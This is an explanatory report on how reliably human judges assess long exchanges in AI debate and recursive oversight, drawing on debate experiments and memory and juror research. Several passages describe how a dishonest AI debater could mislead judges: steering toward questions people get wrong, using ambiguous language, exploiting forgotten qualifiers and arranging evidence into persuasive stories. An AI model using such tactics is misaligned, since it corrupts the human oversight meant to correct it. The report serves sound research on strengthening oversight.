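# How reliably people judge long exchanges between AI systems in debate and recursive oversight

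## What a human judge does in debate and recursive oversight

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a human judge decides which is right. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors do. It is one of several methods of scalable oversight, which aims to give AI systems correct feedback on work that people cannot efficiently check. Much of the research on these methods concerns the AI systems, but the judge matters just as much, because a person has to read a long argument between two well-informed parties, one of them defending a falsehood, and reach the right answer.

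Developers already train AI systems on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until its outputs score highly with the second. The raters need to recognise when the model has done a task well, but they need not be able to do it themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) distinguish tasks people can demonstrate, such as picking up a block, from tasks they can only judge, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to detect, and RLHF can then fail without anyone noticing. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) note in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces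 a model that sounds truthful but may not be.

Irving and colleagues proposed having a second system look for flaws in the first system's answer. Its criticisms might be wrong too, so the first system responds, and the two continue until they reach a point that a person can settle. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they treat as empirical. If that is true, the honest debater should usually win.

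Debaters are trained to win, and one side's gain is the other's loss. A developer can train a model by having it debate copies of itself, much as programs learned to play Go. People are too slow to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a separate judging model on a sample of human verdicts and letting it judge most of the rest. After training, a user can ask the debating model a question and take its answer without a debate. A human verdict therefore affects more than the debate it decides, because it helps train the judging model, which in turn shapes the answers people may later get without a debate.

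### One debate from question to verdict

Michael and colleagues ran debates on questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. The debaters had the story in front of them and the judge did not. This design, information asymmetry, stands in for the gap between a person and an AI system that knows more. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team, though GPT-4 argued in some sessions. A debate went like this:

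1. The judge reads the question and two answers, one of them correct, and states a starting probability for each. Knowing nothing of the story, judges nearly always began close to 50:50.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement at the same time, neither seeing the other's. A statement can run to 750 characters, of which 250 may be verified quotes: passages that the system has checked word for word against the story and highlights for the judge.
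3. The judge replies, perhaps with a question or a demand for evidence, and gives an updated probability, which the debaters can see.
4. The debaters write their rebuttals in turn. The platform shows the judge neither speech until both are in, because the debater with the false answer often takes longer to write.
5. The judge either pays a small penalty for another round or stops, in which case the current probability becomes the verdict.

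The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Judges get the best expected score by reporting their true confidence. If a judge thinks answer A is 80% likely to be right, reporting 80% gives an expected score of about −0.72 before the penalty for continuing, while reporting 99% gives about −1.34, because the score is so much lower in the one case in five where A is wrong. The penalty is included because debaters with unlimited rounds could end up quoting the whole story, and the judge would then know as much as they do.

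In other experiments, the judge does less. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument and 900 words in all. The judge then read the finished transcript. This judge cannot ask what a debater meant, so a misunderstanding in the first round may remain uncorrected when the judge decides. They also ran an interactive version in which the judge could comment after each round.

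### Consultancy and open consultancy

Researchers test what the second debater contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge may question the expert before deciding. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits so that a round of consultancy could hold as much argument and quotation as a round of debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces one expert who may be lying and nobody else can object. It is harsher than ordinary use, in which a model is presumably right more than half the time.

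In open consultancy, the expert argues for the answer it chose itself rather than an assigned one. This is closer to how people consult AI systems, but the judge's score then depends partly on how often the expert is right. If the expert is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 90%, compared with 50% in ordinary consultancy, where the expert is assigned the correct answer half the time. Accuracy figures from the two protocols cannot be compared without knowing how often the expert chose correctly.

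### Recursive protocols

The judges described so far can read the whole exchange. A recursive oversight protocol repeatedly splits a hard question into smaller ones until a person can judge a piece. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe iterated amplification as a method in which people break hard questions into easier ones and a model learns to give answers consistent with the breakdown. The person sees a question and the answers to its parts, but generally not the work behind those answers. Recursive reward modelling, a variant, keeps the human rater used in RLHF but adds AI assistants trained on human ratings of narrower tasks. The rater sees an output and the assistants' evaluations of it.

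Debate becomes recursive when the debaters keep narrowing their dispute. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins, and the judge has heard nothing about beaches or the weather in Alaska. All the possible arguments form a tree, and the debate follows one path through it. Seeing one path is meant to be enough because a strong debater would have chosen a different path if a better one existed. In the versions of recursive debate that theorists now favour, the judge rules only on the last sub-question; the mathematics of why this might suffice comes later. A judge who ruled too early could have picked Bali because it sounded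 warmer, without hearing about the passport, or picked Alaska because of the passport, without hearing about expedited service.

### Accuracy and calibration

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that pick the correct answer. Khan and colleagues compute it for debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side wins by being the stronger debater. For consultancy, they average accuracy over sessions in which the consultant defends the right answer and sessions in which it defends the wrong one.

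Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. A well-calibrated judge who reports 70% confidence on many questions gets about 70% of them right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence (Michael and colleagues used bins ten percentage points wide), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the verdicts:

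ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. On 60, the judge's average confidence is 95% and 51 (85%) are right. On the other 40, average confidence is 65% and 28 (70%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The judge is overconfident in the high-confidence bin and underconfident in the low-confidence one, but these errors don't cancel because the ECE uses the absolute size of each gap.

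A judge can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. Someone who answers "50%" to every question and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. Calibration is valuable because developers can use a calibrated judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to rely on, and a wrong verdict does less damage when the judge reports doubt than when the judge reports 99% confidence.

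### Random and systematic error

Accuracy also doesn't show whether judges' errors are random or systematic, which matters a great deal for training. Suppose careless judges pick the wrong side at random 20% of the time on every question. Over a thousand verdicts, the honest side wins about 800, so a debater is still rewarded more often for being honest. The noise slows learning but doesn't reverse it. Now suppose judges are always right on four-fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest, because there the false answer fits a common intuition. Accuracy is again 80%, but on that last fifth every verdict rewards the wrong answer, and a model trained on the verdicts will learn to give it.

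This is why Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. That reasoning doesn't apply when a person uses a single debate to approve a single piece of work, because there are no other judgments to offset an error, and a careless mistake does as much harm as a biased one.

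Training can also make systematic error worse. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that do safety research and are trained on human approval of the results. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers miss, even if the AI has no intent to deceive.

In recursive debate, the judge can also be led into error because the debaters influence which question finally reaches the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, starts by assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, say 2%, without anyone knowing which. If that means 2% of the questions people normally meet, skilled debaters might steer towards unusual questions that people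 mostly get wrong, and the judge could then be wrong most of the time.

The institute's partial remedy is to let the debater who attacks a claim overwrite the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. A claim then wins only if the argument for it holds up whichever answers the attacker overwrites. A reader of the post asked how anyone could verify the fraction by experiment when many of the important questions have no known answers. Knowing which questions the debaters tend to produce is not enough, because someone still has to know how often people get them wrong.

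### The case for experiments on judges

Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that AI safety had neglected the human side of the problem. People answering questions directly are biased and lack specialist knowledge, and some problems take more computation than a person can do. Debate might get round these limits, because a judge can follow an argument they could never have come up with. But a judge with strong confirmation bias (the tendency to seek, favour and recall what supports an existing belief) may accept misleading evidence and reject the explanation of why it misleads, in which case a debater's best strategy is to exploit the bias. Irving and Askell guessed that judges above some threshold of ability get better answers from debate than they could reach alone, while judges below it get worse ones. They said this was only intuition, and that nobody knew which side of the threshold people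 were on.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed testing human judges without any machine learning, by having people play the debaters. This was partly because AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language, though experiments by Khan and colleagues show that they now can. The other reason, that training algorithms change while human judges stay much the same, still seems sound.

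Such an experiment is harder to design than it looks. The experimenter has to know the true answer without the judge knowing it. The false answer has to be plausible, the judge needs at least one fact to check, and nothing in tone or timing should give the liar away. The debaters also have to be skilled, because an honest debater's win over a clumsy liar is little evidence that the method works. Irving and Askell worried most about an experiment that makes a method appear to work when it does not.

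Informal trials of debate show how easily judging can go wrong. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, a single pixel revealed by each. The honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game as a test of AI debate by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people lie slowly and an AI system might not. Two other debates offer only anecdotal evidence. In the first, experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In the second, on quantum computing, the judge could ask questions, and the judge and all the later readers of the transcript identified the honest side.

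Irving and Askell drew up questions for social scientists about how good untrained people are at judging, whether anyone can pick out the good judges, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether training improves it. They also asked which questions and styles of argument people judge best, and whether teams do better than individuals. They took as their model research on forecasting, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

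### Human input in the 2025 safety case sketch

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and was trained through debate. Their safety case needs four claims: that the system has learned through training to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the system's error rate stays low once it is in use, and that the remaining errors cannot combine to cause a disaster.

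The second claim involves human judges. Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure that works through every possible argument and counterargument and submits the end of each line of argument to a simulated human judge, a model that predicts what a person would decide. This procedure would take far too much computation to run, but debate is supposed to reach the same result with a feasible amount. Even if it does, the result is only as good as the judgements that go into it. The sketch therefore requires people's systematic error to be small and the simulation to add little error of its own.

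For the first of these, Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the right answers are known. People who judge well there may not judge well in fields where nobody can check the answers. In those fields researchers could look for known biases, but this would not catch unknown ones, and nobody can yet say how much systematic error would be too much. Buhl and colleagues restrict the sketch to AI research partly because they expect less bias there than on moral or emotional subjects. They still consider getting good human input one of the hardest parts of the case, and they think the whole argument is weak with current techniques.

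A year later Bowkis and colleagues, including some of the same people, questioned a related assumption that existing protocols rely on, that one person can judge each small piece of a problem clearly and correctly. Some pieces remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting the problem helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and whether that is true of safety research is an open question. Combining the judgements is also a problem. Ten papers that share a mistaken assumption look like ten separate pieces of evidence, so a person who judges each paper correctly on its own can still end up far too confident.

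### What the institute lists as unsolved

Irving, now chief scientist at UK AISI, posted the institute's research agenda on the subject, *Cognitive Science*, in August 2025. *Cognitive Science* lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human judges. It treats the remedy as a design problem, which is to find an arrangement of people and AI assistants that trains a model to produce good outputs despite the judges' limits.

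Many of the open questions are about how to collect verdicts. Nobody has established whether training improves when developers give more weight to confident judges, pool several judges' verdicts, or let judges talk to each other before they decide. More time per verdict might help, but it also means fewer verdicts. It is unclear whether people ask an expert system the most informative questions, and whether they use AI assistants sensibly, ignore them, or follow them uncritically. Laypeople sometimes gauge a human expert by surface features such as tone and crispness, and UK AISI asks whether AI systems have any similar features that a judge could trust.

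Other gaps concern the protocols. In early human trials, dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language. Researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to stop this, and the institute wants someone to replicate its benefit with human participants. The institute also wants human trials of a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, and tests of whether small changes in a protocol's inputs produce large changes in its outputs.

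The workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), which has authors from the institute, also raises the more basic question of what human feedback measures. Psychologists have long known that an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people choose, that an initial number pulls later estimates towards it, and that people stop searching once they find something good enough. Researchers have rarely applied these findings to judgements of open-ended text. The institute's list of open questions also doesn't include what a judge remembers of a transcript when deciding. A judge who remembers only the gist of an early argument may be weighing something other than what the debater wrote.

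## What people remember of a long exchange

Readers remember the meaning of a text much longer than its wording. After a long debate, a judge can usually say what each side argued but would struggle to repeat more than a few sentences. Psychologists distinguish gist memory, which is memory for meaning, from verbatim memory, which is memory for exact wording and detail. A judge can base a verdict on either, and the two sometimes lead to different verdicts.

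Most of what psychologists know about how people remember long exchanges comes from experiments on sentences, conversations and stories. No published experiment appears to have measured what judges remember of a debate between AI systems, so applying these results to debate judges is an inference.

### Verbatim and gist memory

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna have developed since about 1990, holds that people form two separate memories of what they read, a verbatim memory of the words and a gist memory of their meaning. Psychologists once assumed that a reader works out what the words mean and then forgets them, so that gist is whatever remains of the verbatim memory. Helm and Reyna (2023), in *Fuzzy trace theory*, say that people form both memories at the same time and that the one a person relies on influences the decision they make.

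Much of the evidence comes from the theory's own developers. In the mid-1990s Reyna and Kiernan had people read sentences such as "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table," and then asked which sentences they had seen. People sometimes accepted "The bird is under the table," which they had not seen but could infer from the other two. If gist came from verbatim memory, recognising the original sentences should have been correlated with accepting the inference. Reyna and Kiernan found no correlation soon after people read the sentences. They found a positive one after a week, because by then people were using gist to judge both the original sentences and the inference. When people had seen the sentences repeatedly and took the test immediately, the correlation was negative, because they used their memory of the exact words to reject the inference.

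People forget wording faster than meaning, and those who still remember the wording can use it to notice when they have mistaken an inference for a statement. A judge may be able to do this when reading a rebuttal a minute after the speech it answers, but probably not when returning to the debate the next day. Asking oneself again whether a debater said something doesn't help much either, because people who mistake an inference for a statement tend to give the same answer when asked later. They are more consistent than people who remember a real sentence, whose memory of the wording fades in the meantime.

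Adults also prefer to reason from gist when the task allows it. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a person choosing between two options starts with the crudest distinction that might separate them, such as some money versus no money. If that fails, they try "more" versus "less," and they use the exact figures only when they have to. The gist of a figure depends on its context. A 20% chance is low for rain but high for a heart attack.

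How automatically people form gist is less certain. Greene, Guitard and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term representational costs of overloading working memory*, showed people pictures of objects in runs of two or six, for a quarter of a second each. Six is more than most people can hold in mind, and the 40 older adults in the main experiment managed between four and five. When an object had come in a run of six, participants were later worse at retrieving even its gist, meaning what kind of thing it was. The loss persisted in a second experiment, with 121 people, that made long-term memory for the objects part of the task. Briefly flashed pictures are very different from paragraphs of argument, but Greene and colleagues note that forming gist may take more effort in reading, where each sentence has to connect with the one before. A judge following several disputed claims at once might lose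 the point of one as well as its wording.

### Where gist helps a judge and where it fails

In 1973 John Dean, Richard Nixon's former White House counsel, testified to the Senate about conversations that Nixon had secretly taped. Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with the tapes and found Dean wrong in many details but right about the fundamentals. For example, Dean recalled Nixon saying that "a million dollars is no problem," when Nixon had actually said that one could get a million dollars in cash and that he knew where. Dean's version was still accurate enough for a senator to judge whether the president had been willing to consider paying blackmail.

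Remembering exact details can make people reason worse. Brainerd and Reyna gave people problems in which the numbers suggested a wrong answer and the overall pattern suggested the right one. People reasoned better when the experimenters removed the numbers, and those who remembered the numbers worse tended to do better. Judges of debates often need the overall pattern too. They have to know which claims support which answer and whether the other side has refuted any of them, and most of the exact wording doesn't affect this.

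Remembering the gist is not enough when the answer depends on a detail it leaves out. Suppose a debater writes that the captain in a story never suspected the engineer before the landing, and the judge remembers only that the captain never suspected the engineer. If the question is why the captain locked the engineer out at the end, the judge has forgotten the most important words, "before the landing", which leave open that the captain became suspicious later.

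Judges can forget definitions in the same way. A debater defending the answer "one of the crew survived" might explain in the opening speech that "crew" includes the passengers who took over the dead pilots' duties. Three rounds later, the judge remembers that a crew member survived but has forgotten that the debater was using "crew" in an unusual sense.

In the vacation debate, one side says that expedited service can deliver a passport in two weeks. A judge might naturally forget the number and remember only that the passport can be rushed, which favours Bali. If the flight leaves in twelve days, that gist points to the wrong answer.

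A judge who knew in advance that twelve days was the limit would pay attention to the figure. This is consistent with fuzzy-trace theory, since people do turn to exact figures when cruder distinctions fail. But in a debate, the judge often comes across the detail before knowing that it matters, and may remember only the gist by the time another speech makes it important.

### How much people recall of a conversation

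To measure memory for conversation, researchers typically record two people talking, wait, and ask each of them to report everything that was said, without prompts (free recall). They divide the recording into idea units, the smallest pieces of meaning they count, and check how many appear in the report in any wording. Across studies with delays from several minutes to several weeks, people recalled between 0 and 20% of the idea units.

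Samp and Humphreys (2007) had people solve a problem together for five minutes and tested them five minutes later. Participants recalled 14% of the conversation. Stafford and Daly (1984) found 10% recall after seven minutes of unstructured talk and the same delay, with individual scores among their 128 participants ranging from zero to 40%. Ross and Sicoly (1979) waited three or four days, after which people recalled 6% of their own statements and 3% of their partner's. *Understanding Differences in Conversational Memory* (Humphreys, 2003) cites a 1987 study in which recall had fallen to 4% after a month.

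The evidence so far does not suggest that people remember arguments better than small talk. Humphreys ran five-minute conversations with 144 pairs, some agreeing and some disagreeing, and found no significant difference in how much people recalled. Diachek and Brown-Schmidt (2024), in *Linguistic features of spontaneous speech predict conversational recall*, looked at individual remarks in the conversations of 59 pairs and found that disagreement between the speakers did not predict which remarks they would recall. Hesitations such as "um" and listener responses such as "ok" or "yeah" did, but a transcript of two language models arguing would usually contain neither.

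Diachek and Brown-Schmidt, like Ross and Sicoly, found that people remember their own words better than their partner's, although Humphreys cites two older studies that found the opposite. If the newer result is right, a judge who questions the debaters will remember their own questions better than what the debaters said. People who take part in a conversation also understand and remember more of it than people who only listen. So a judge who reads a finished transcript, as in Khan and colleagues' main experiments, should remember less than one who can interrupt.

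These low figures measure what people can recall without help. People do much better when given a cue. In 1984 Hjelmquist found that people could tell exact transcriptions of a conversation from paraphrases of it, so they must have remembered some of the wording as well as the gist. Debaters often restate what their opponent said earlier, and a judge who could not have repeated the original sentence might still notice that the restatement is slightly off.

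### False memories and wrong sources

People who recall little of a conversation may still recall that part accurately. They tend to leave out what they are unsure of, so a longer delay reduces how much they report more than how accurately they report it. In a 1996 study by Miller and colleagues, only 7% of what people reported was wrong. But in Ross and Sicoly's experiment, only 56% of the statements people attributed to their partner were accurate. The results may differ partly because Ross and Sicoly's participants had read material before the conversation and were tested days after it. Their most common mistakes were attributing to their partner something they had read, and reporting their own inference as something that had been said.

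Both mistakes could easily happen in a debate. Say a debater writes that the doctor was alone with the sample on the night it vanished. The judge may later remember the debater showing that the doctor took it. The honest opponent can't quote the false claim and refute it, because it appears nowhere in the transcript.

In a source error, a person remembers content correctly but attributes it to the wrong speaker or origin. Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur (1999), in *The Accuracy of Mothers' Memories of Conversations With Their Preschool Children*, had mothers ask their four-year-olds about a play session the mothers had missed, and about three days later tested the mothers' memory of the conversation. The mothers were poor at remembering who had said what and how they had obtained information from the child, which matters because prompted answers are less reliable than volunteered ones.

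People who forget who said something tend to guess from what seems likely. They attribute a remark about the law to the lawyer rather than the doctor, and they confuse speakers who belong to the same social group. Two copies of one language model, writing in the same style under the labels A and B, give a judge very few cues for telling them apart. The judge might remember a concession as coming from the wrong debater, or attribute an objection to the side it was made against. In *The organization of memory for conversation*, Evans, Polyn and colleagues had people talk in pairs for 15 minutes and recall the conversation 20 minutes, about four days and about ten days later. Recall of these human conversations was organised partly by speaker, as well as by topic and by the order in which things came up. It followed that order most closely in the first recall and less closely after four days.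 A judge who forgets the order may no longer know whether an objection came before or after the answer to it.

People often forget where a statement came from before they forget the statement itself, so a message from a discredited source can become more persuasive with time. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. In a debate, a judge might catch one side misquoting the story in the first round and discount everything it said there. If the judge returns to the case a few days later, they may remember the claims more easily than the reason for distrusting them. The effect depends on a delay, so it should matter less for a judge who reads and decides in one sitting.

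What people talk about afterwards also changes what they can recall. Coman, Manier and Hirst found in 2009 that when people discussed some parts of their experience of the September 11 attacks, the parts they left out became harder to remember. Judges may likewise find it harder to remember earlier points that the debaters choose not to bring up again in the last round.

### How recall changes with length

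Most of these conversations lasted under 15 minutes, so recent work on stories gives a better idea of how memory changes as a text gets longer. Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives*, gave each of eight first-person stories, 18 to 130 clauses long, to about 200 people. Half the readers retold the story. The other half saw ten clauses, some real and some invented, and said whether each had been in the story.

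Readers sometimes say yes by guessing, and the invented clauses show how often. Suppose a reader always recognises a clause that they have retained, and otherwise says yes as often as they do to an invented one. If L is the number of clauses in the story, M the number retained, P_h the share of real clauses accepted and P_f the share of invented clauses accepted, then

P_h = M/L + (1 − M/L) × P_f, which gives M/L = (P_h − P_f) / (1 − P_f).

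For example, a group that accepts 79% of the real clauses and 30% of the invented ones has retained (0.79 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 70%. Georgiou and colleagues found about the same. Readers also recognised clauses that hardly anyone had retold. The share of clauses they recognised differed by less than 15 percentage points between the most and least often retold.

This may be somewhat reassuring for a judge, but the test was fairly easy. According to the appendix of *Human Memory for Meaningful Narratives*, the researchers told a language model to write invented clauses with completely new plot elements. Rejecting those is much easier than noticing that "never" has become "rarely."

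In free recall, more people retold a clause the closer it was to the overall meaning of the story, although this relation weakened in longer stories. The appendix includes one person's version of a 19-clause story about a boy scout who gets cramps during a race. GPT-4 scored it as containing 8 of the 19 clauses. The version includes the cramps, the cry for help, the fact that nobody believed him, and the rescue. It leaves out the reason nobody believed him, which was that the other boys thought he was falling behind and wanted to catch up. Anyone judging whether the boys had behaved reasonably would need that clause.

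Georgiou and colleagues also scrambled the clauses of some stories. Recognition barely changed, but free recall fell sharply. People tended to retell events in an order closer to the original story than to the scrambled version they had read, apparently rebuilding a story that made sense. If judges do this with arguments, they may remember an argument with a gap as more complete than it was.

The number of clauses that people recalled rose roughly in line with the length of the story, but for the longest story this partly reflects the scoring. Its readers sometimes summarized several clauses in one sentence, and the scorer often counted all of those clauses as recalled. Zhong, Can and colleagues (2024), in *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory*, instead counted the clauses in people's own retellings, using 11 stories of 19 to 194 clauses with 100 readers each. Retellings of longer stories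 were longer, but not in proportion, and each clause of a retelling covered more of the original.

Their explanation treats a remembered story as a tree. At the top is the whole story, which divides into up to four main points, each of which divides into up to four finer ones, and so on down to single clauses. Someone retelling the story works down from the top while keeping the higher points in mind. Zhong and colleagues assume that people can hold about four things in mind at once, so the retelling stops at the fourth level, with one clause for each point reached. The fourth level has at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 points. In a short story many of those places are empty, and in a very long one almost none are. The average length of a retelling, C, is therefore

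C = 64 × (1 − P₀),

where P₀ is the chance that a place on the fourth level is empty. However long the story gets, the retelling stays below about 64 clauses and each clause has to cover more.

The model matched the data well even though Zhong and colleagues had not tuned its two parameters to fit. But none of the stories was long enough to test the ceiling, and all were of the same type. Language models did the scoring, and when a retelling was very abstract, people disagreed about which parts of the story it covered. An argument may not divide into a tree as neatly as a story does, since one fact can support several claims.

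### A debate with 400 idea units

If a debate contains 400 idea units and the judge recalls them at Samp and Humphreys' rate of 14%, the judge will remember 56. At Stafford and Daly's 10% the number would be 40, and at the top of the usual range it would be 80. If the judge had the same independent 14% chance of recalling each unit, they would recall both a claim and its qualifier about one time in fifty (0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02). In practice, the chances are neither equal nor independent. People recall central points more often than the average unit, and they probably recall a qualifier less often than the claim it limits.

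However, 14% may be too low for a written debate. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, retellings drew on about half of a story's clauses. Unlike people in a conversation, readers of a story don't have to plan what to say next, and they have only one line of events to follow. Readers of a debate transcript don't have to plan a reply either, but they have to follow two cases while the debaters keep interrupting each other. Their recall rate could fall anywhere between roughly 14% and 50%, and we would need an experiment to find out where.

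A debate of 400 idea units would also be long. The longest story in Georgiou and colleagues' study had 130 clauses in 1,469 words, or about eleven words per clause. At that density, Khan and colleagues' 900-word debates would have about 80 clauses, and a debate of 400 clauses would take about 4,500 words. Idea units can be smaller than clauses, so 400 of them might fit in a shorter text. A judge who recalled 14% of an 80-unit debate would remember about eleven units.

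Under the tree model, a judge's memory would be coarser for longer debates. If the judge retains half of a 400-clause debate but can produce at most 64 clauses when recalling it, each recalled clause has to summarize at least three of the original ones on average. For a debate ten times as long, each would have to summarize at least thirty-one, and the judge would lose most of the conditions and definitions in them.

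### Whether access to the transcript solves the problem

A judge can usually reread the transcript, because it is still on the screen. Participants in the conversation and story experiments could not, because the original was gone by the time of the test. Georgiou and colleagues' readers also could not set their own pace, since the text moved past at about 12 characters a second. A judge who can scroll back can check the exact wording, the figures and the name of the speaker. For checking whether a debater wrote "never" or "never before the landing," a few seconds of rereading is more reliable than memory.

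But the judge first has to think of that question. A judge who remembers that the captain never suspected the engineer doesn't sense that anything is missing, so they have no reason to look. People go back to check when they feel unsure or when something conflicts with what they remember, and a clear but wrong gist gives them neither signal. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people also represent information in memory while it is still in front of them, so a judge who has the text in view may still reason from memory. A judge who reread everything wouldn't have to choose what to check, but 4,500 words would take about half an hour at the pace of the story experiment. They would also form a second gist, this time already thinking they know what the text says.

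In debate, an honest opponent who sees that a qualifier matters can quote it and tell the judge where to find it, which no one does for an ordinary reader. The quotation gives the judge the kind of precise cue that brought out people's memory for wording in Hjelmquist's study, and it saves searching the whole transcript. This is probably the best reason to expect memory to matter less in debate than the recall figures suggest. In consultancy, the judge has no opposing debater to point out the qualifier.

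But the opponent can only correct a misreading they know about, as the trial debate on theoretical computer science showed. When the judge reads a finished transcript, the debaters have to guess which points the judge will get wrong, and they have limited space for reminders. Notes or a panel of quotations might help, but the judge or someone else has to choose what to include. That choice also depends on gist, and a judge's prior beliefs partly determine the gist they take from the exchange.

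Researchers could test much of this with existing methods. They could let some judges keep the transcript and take it away from others before the verdict, then compare accuracy and record which passages the first group reopened. *Recall of Videotaped Conversations* tested 40 students after a first and then a second viewing of the same conversation, which is a precedent for studying a second pass. After the verdict, judges could take a recognition test with false items that change a single qualifier from the transcript or attribute a real statement to the wrong debater. If judges fail on those items with the transcript open, then access to it is not enough to prevent such errors.

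## How prior beliefs change what a judge remembers and accepts

Two judges can read the same transcript and disagree about what it contained. Each fills in what the debaters leave out with whatever seems plausible, given how such a story or dispute usually goes in their view. As a judge begins to favour one answer, they also start to remember and weigh the arguments in ways that support it. Psychologists have studied these effects mostly with folk tales, mock trials and political arguments rather than debates between AI systems.

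### Memory as reconstruction

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett gave the classic account in *Remembering* (1932). He had English readers study "The War of the Ghosts," a Native American tale in which a young man joins a war party, receives a wound that doesn't hurt, and dies the next morning. Bartlett asked them to retell it after about 15 minutes and again after days, months or years. The retellings became shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, and seal hunting became fishing. Many readers left out the ghosts or explained them away, and they supplied reasons for unexplained events.

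Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story each time they recall it. They often begin with a general impression or attitude, then construct details that justify it, using what they know about how such events usually go. His procedures were informal and he reported few statistics, but Bergman and Roediger repeated the experiment under stricter conditions in 1999 and also found that distortions increased with delay.

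A debate judge already favours one answer, and that attitude may influence which of their own inferences they later remember as something a debater said. Bartlett chose a tale that his readers would find strange, so his examples probably overstate how much a judge would distort a transcript within an hour of reading it. But such errors tend to shift what is remembered towards what the reader expected, so judges with the same expectations would tend to err in the same direction.

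### The stories jurors construct

Jurors have a similar task to debate judges. They hear a lot of evidence in a jumbled order from two opposing sides, and must choose between a few set verdicts. Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, had people from jury pools decide a murder case and describe their reasoning in interviews. The jurors had organised the evidence into a story with motives, actions and consequences, rather than a list of points for and against. Those who chose different verdicts told different stories, although they understood the legal definitions in much the same way.

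Pennington and Hastie's *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987) describes the story model of how jurors reach a verdict. According to the model, jurors construct a story to explain the evidence and base their verdict on that story, not directly on the evidence. They learn what each verdict requires and choose the one that fits the story best. They prefer a story that is complete, consistent and plausible, and the model predicts that they will be less confident if a second story also explains the evidence well.

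Prior beliefs affect the story people build from trial evidence because that evidence always has gaps. Witnesses rarely see everything, and nobody can observe a motive. In *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008), 20 students thought aloud about lawsuits against corporations, and 15 of them relied mainly on a chronological narrative. They inferred many of the causal links themselves, and the motive they supplied most often was corporate greed. Hastie also suggests that beliefs about the police explain why Black and white Americans reacted differently to the verdict in O. J. Simpson's murder trial. People who knew many stories of police racism found it easier to believe that a detective had planted evidence.

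The story also influences what jurors think they heard. When Pennington and Hastie tested mock jurors' memory of a trial, the jurors were more likely to say they had heard a sentence if it came from the story behind their own verdict than if it came from a story they had rejected. This was true whether or not anyone had said the sentence at the trial.

Jurors could decide first and then construct a story to justify the decision, so these results don't show that stories cause verdicts. To test whether they do, Pennington and Hastie changed only the order of the evidence. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 prosecution statements followed by 50 defence statements. Each side's statements came either in story order, which followed the events, or in witness order, which followed the original testimony.

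When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% of the students chose a guilty verdict, compared with 31% when only the defence's was. The figure was 59% when both sides used story order and 63% when neither did. Students also rated a side's case as stronger when its evidence came in story order, and their rating of one side depended partly on how the other side had presented its evidence. Students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident, which did not fit the model so well, because two good stories should have left them less sure.

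The order of the evidence had a large effect here even though it had no bearing on whether the defendant was guilty. A debater with a false answer could therefore gain by arranging quotations into a smooth sequence of events while the honest debater answers points one at a time. The honest debater can tell a story too, but a weak story may be worse than none. Hastie cites an experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) in which mock jurors gave more guilty verdicts after a weak defence story than after no defence story.

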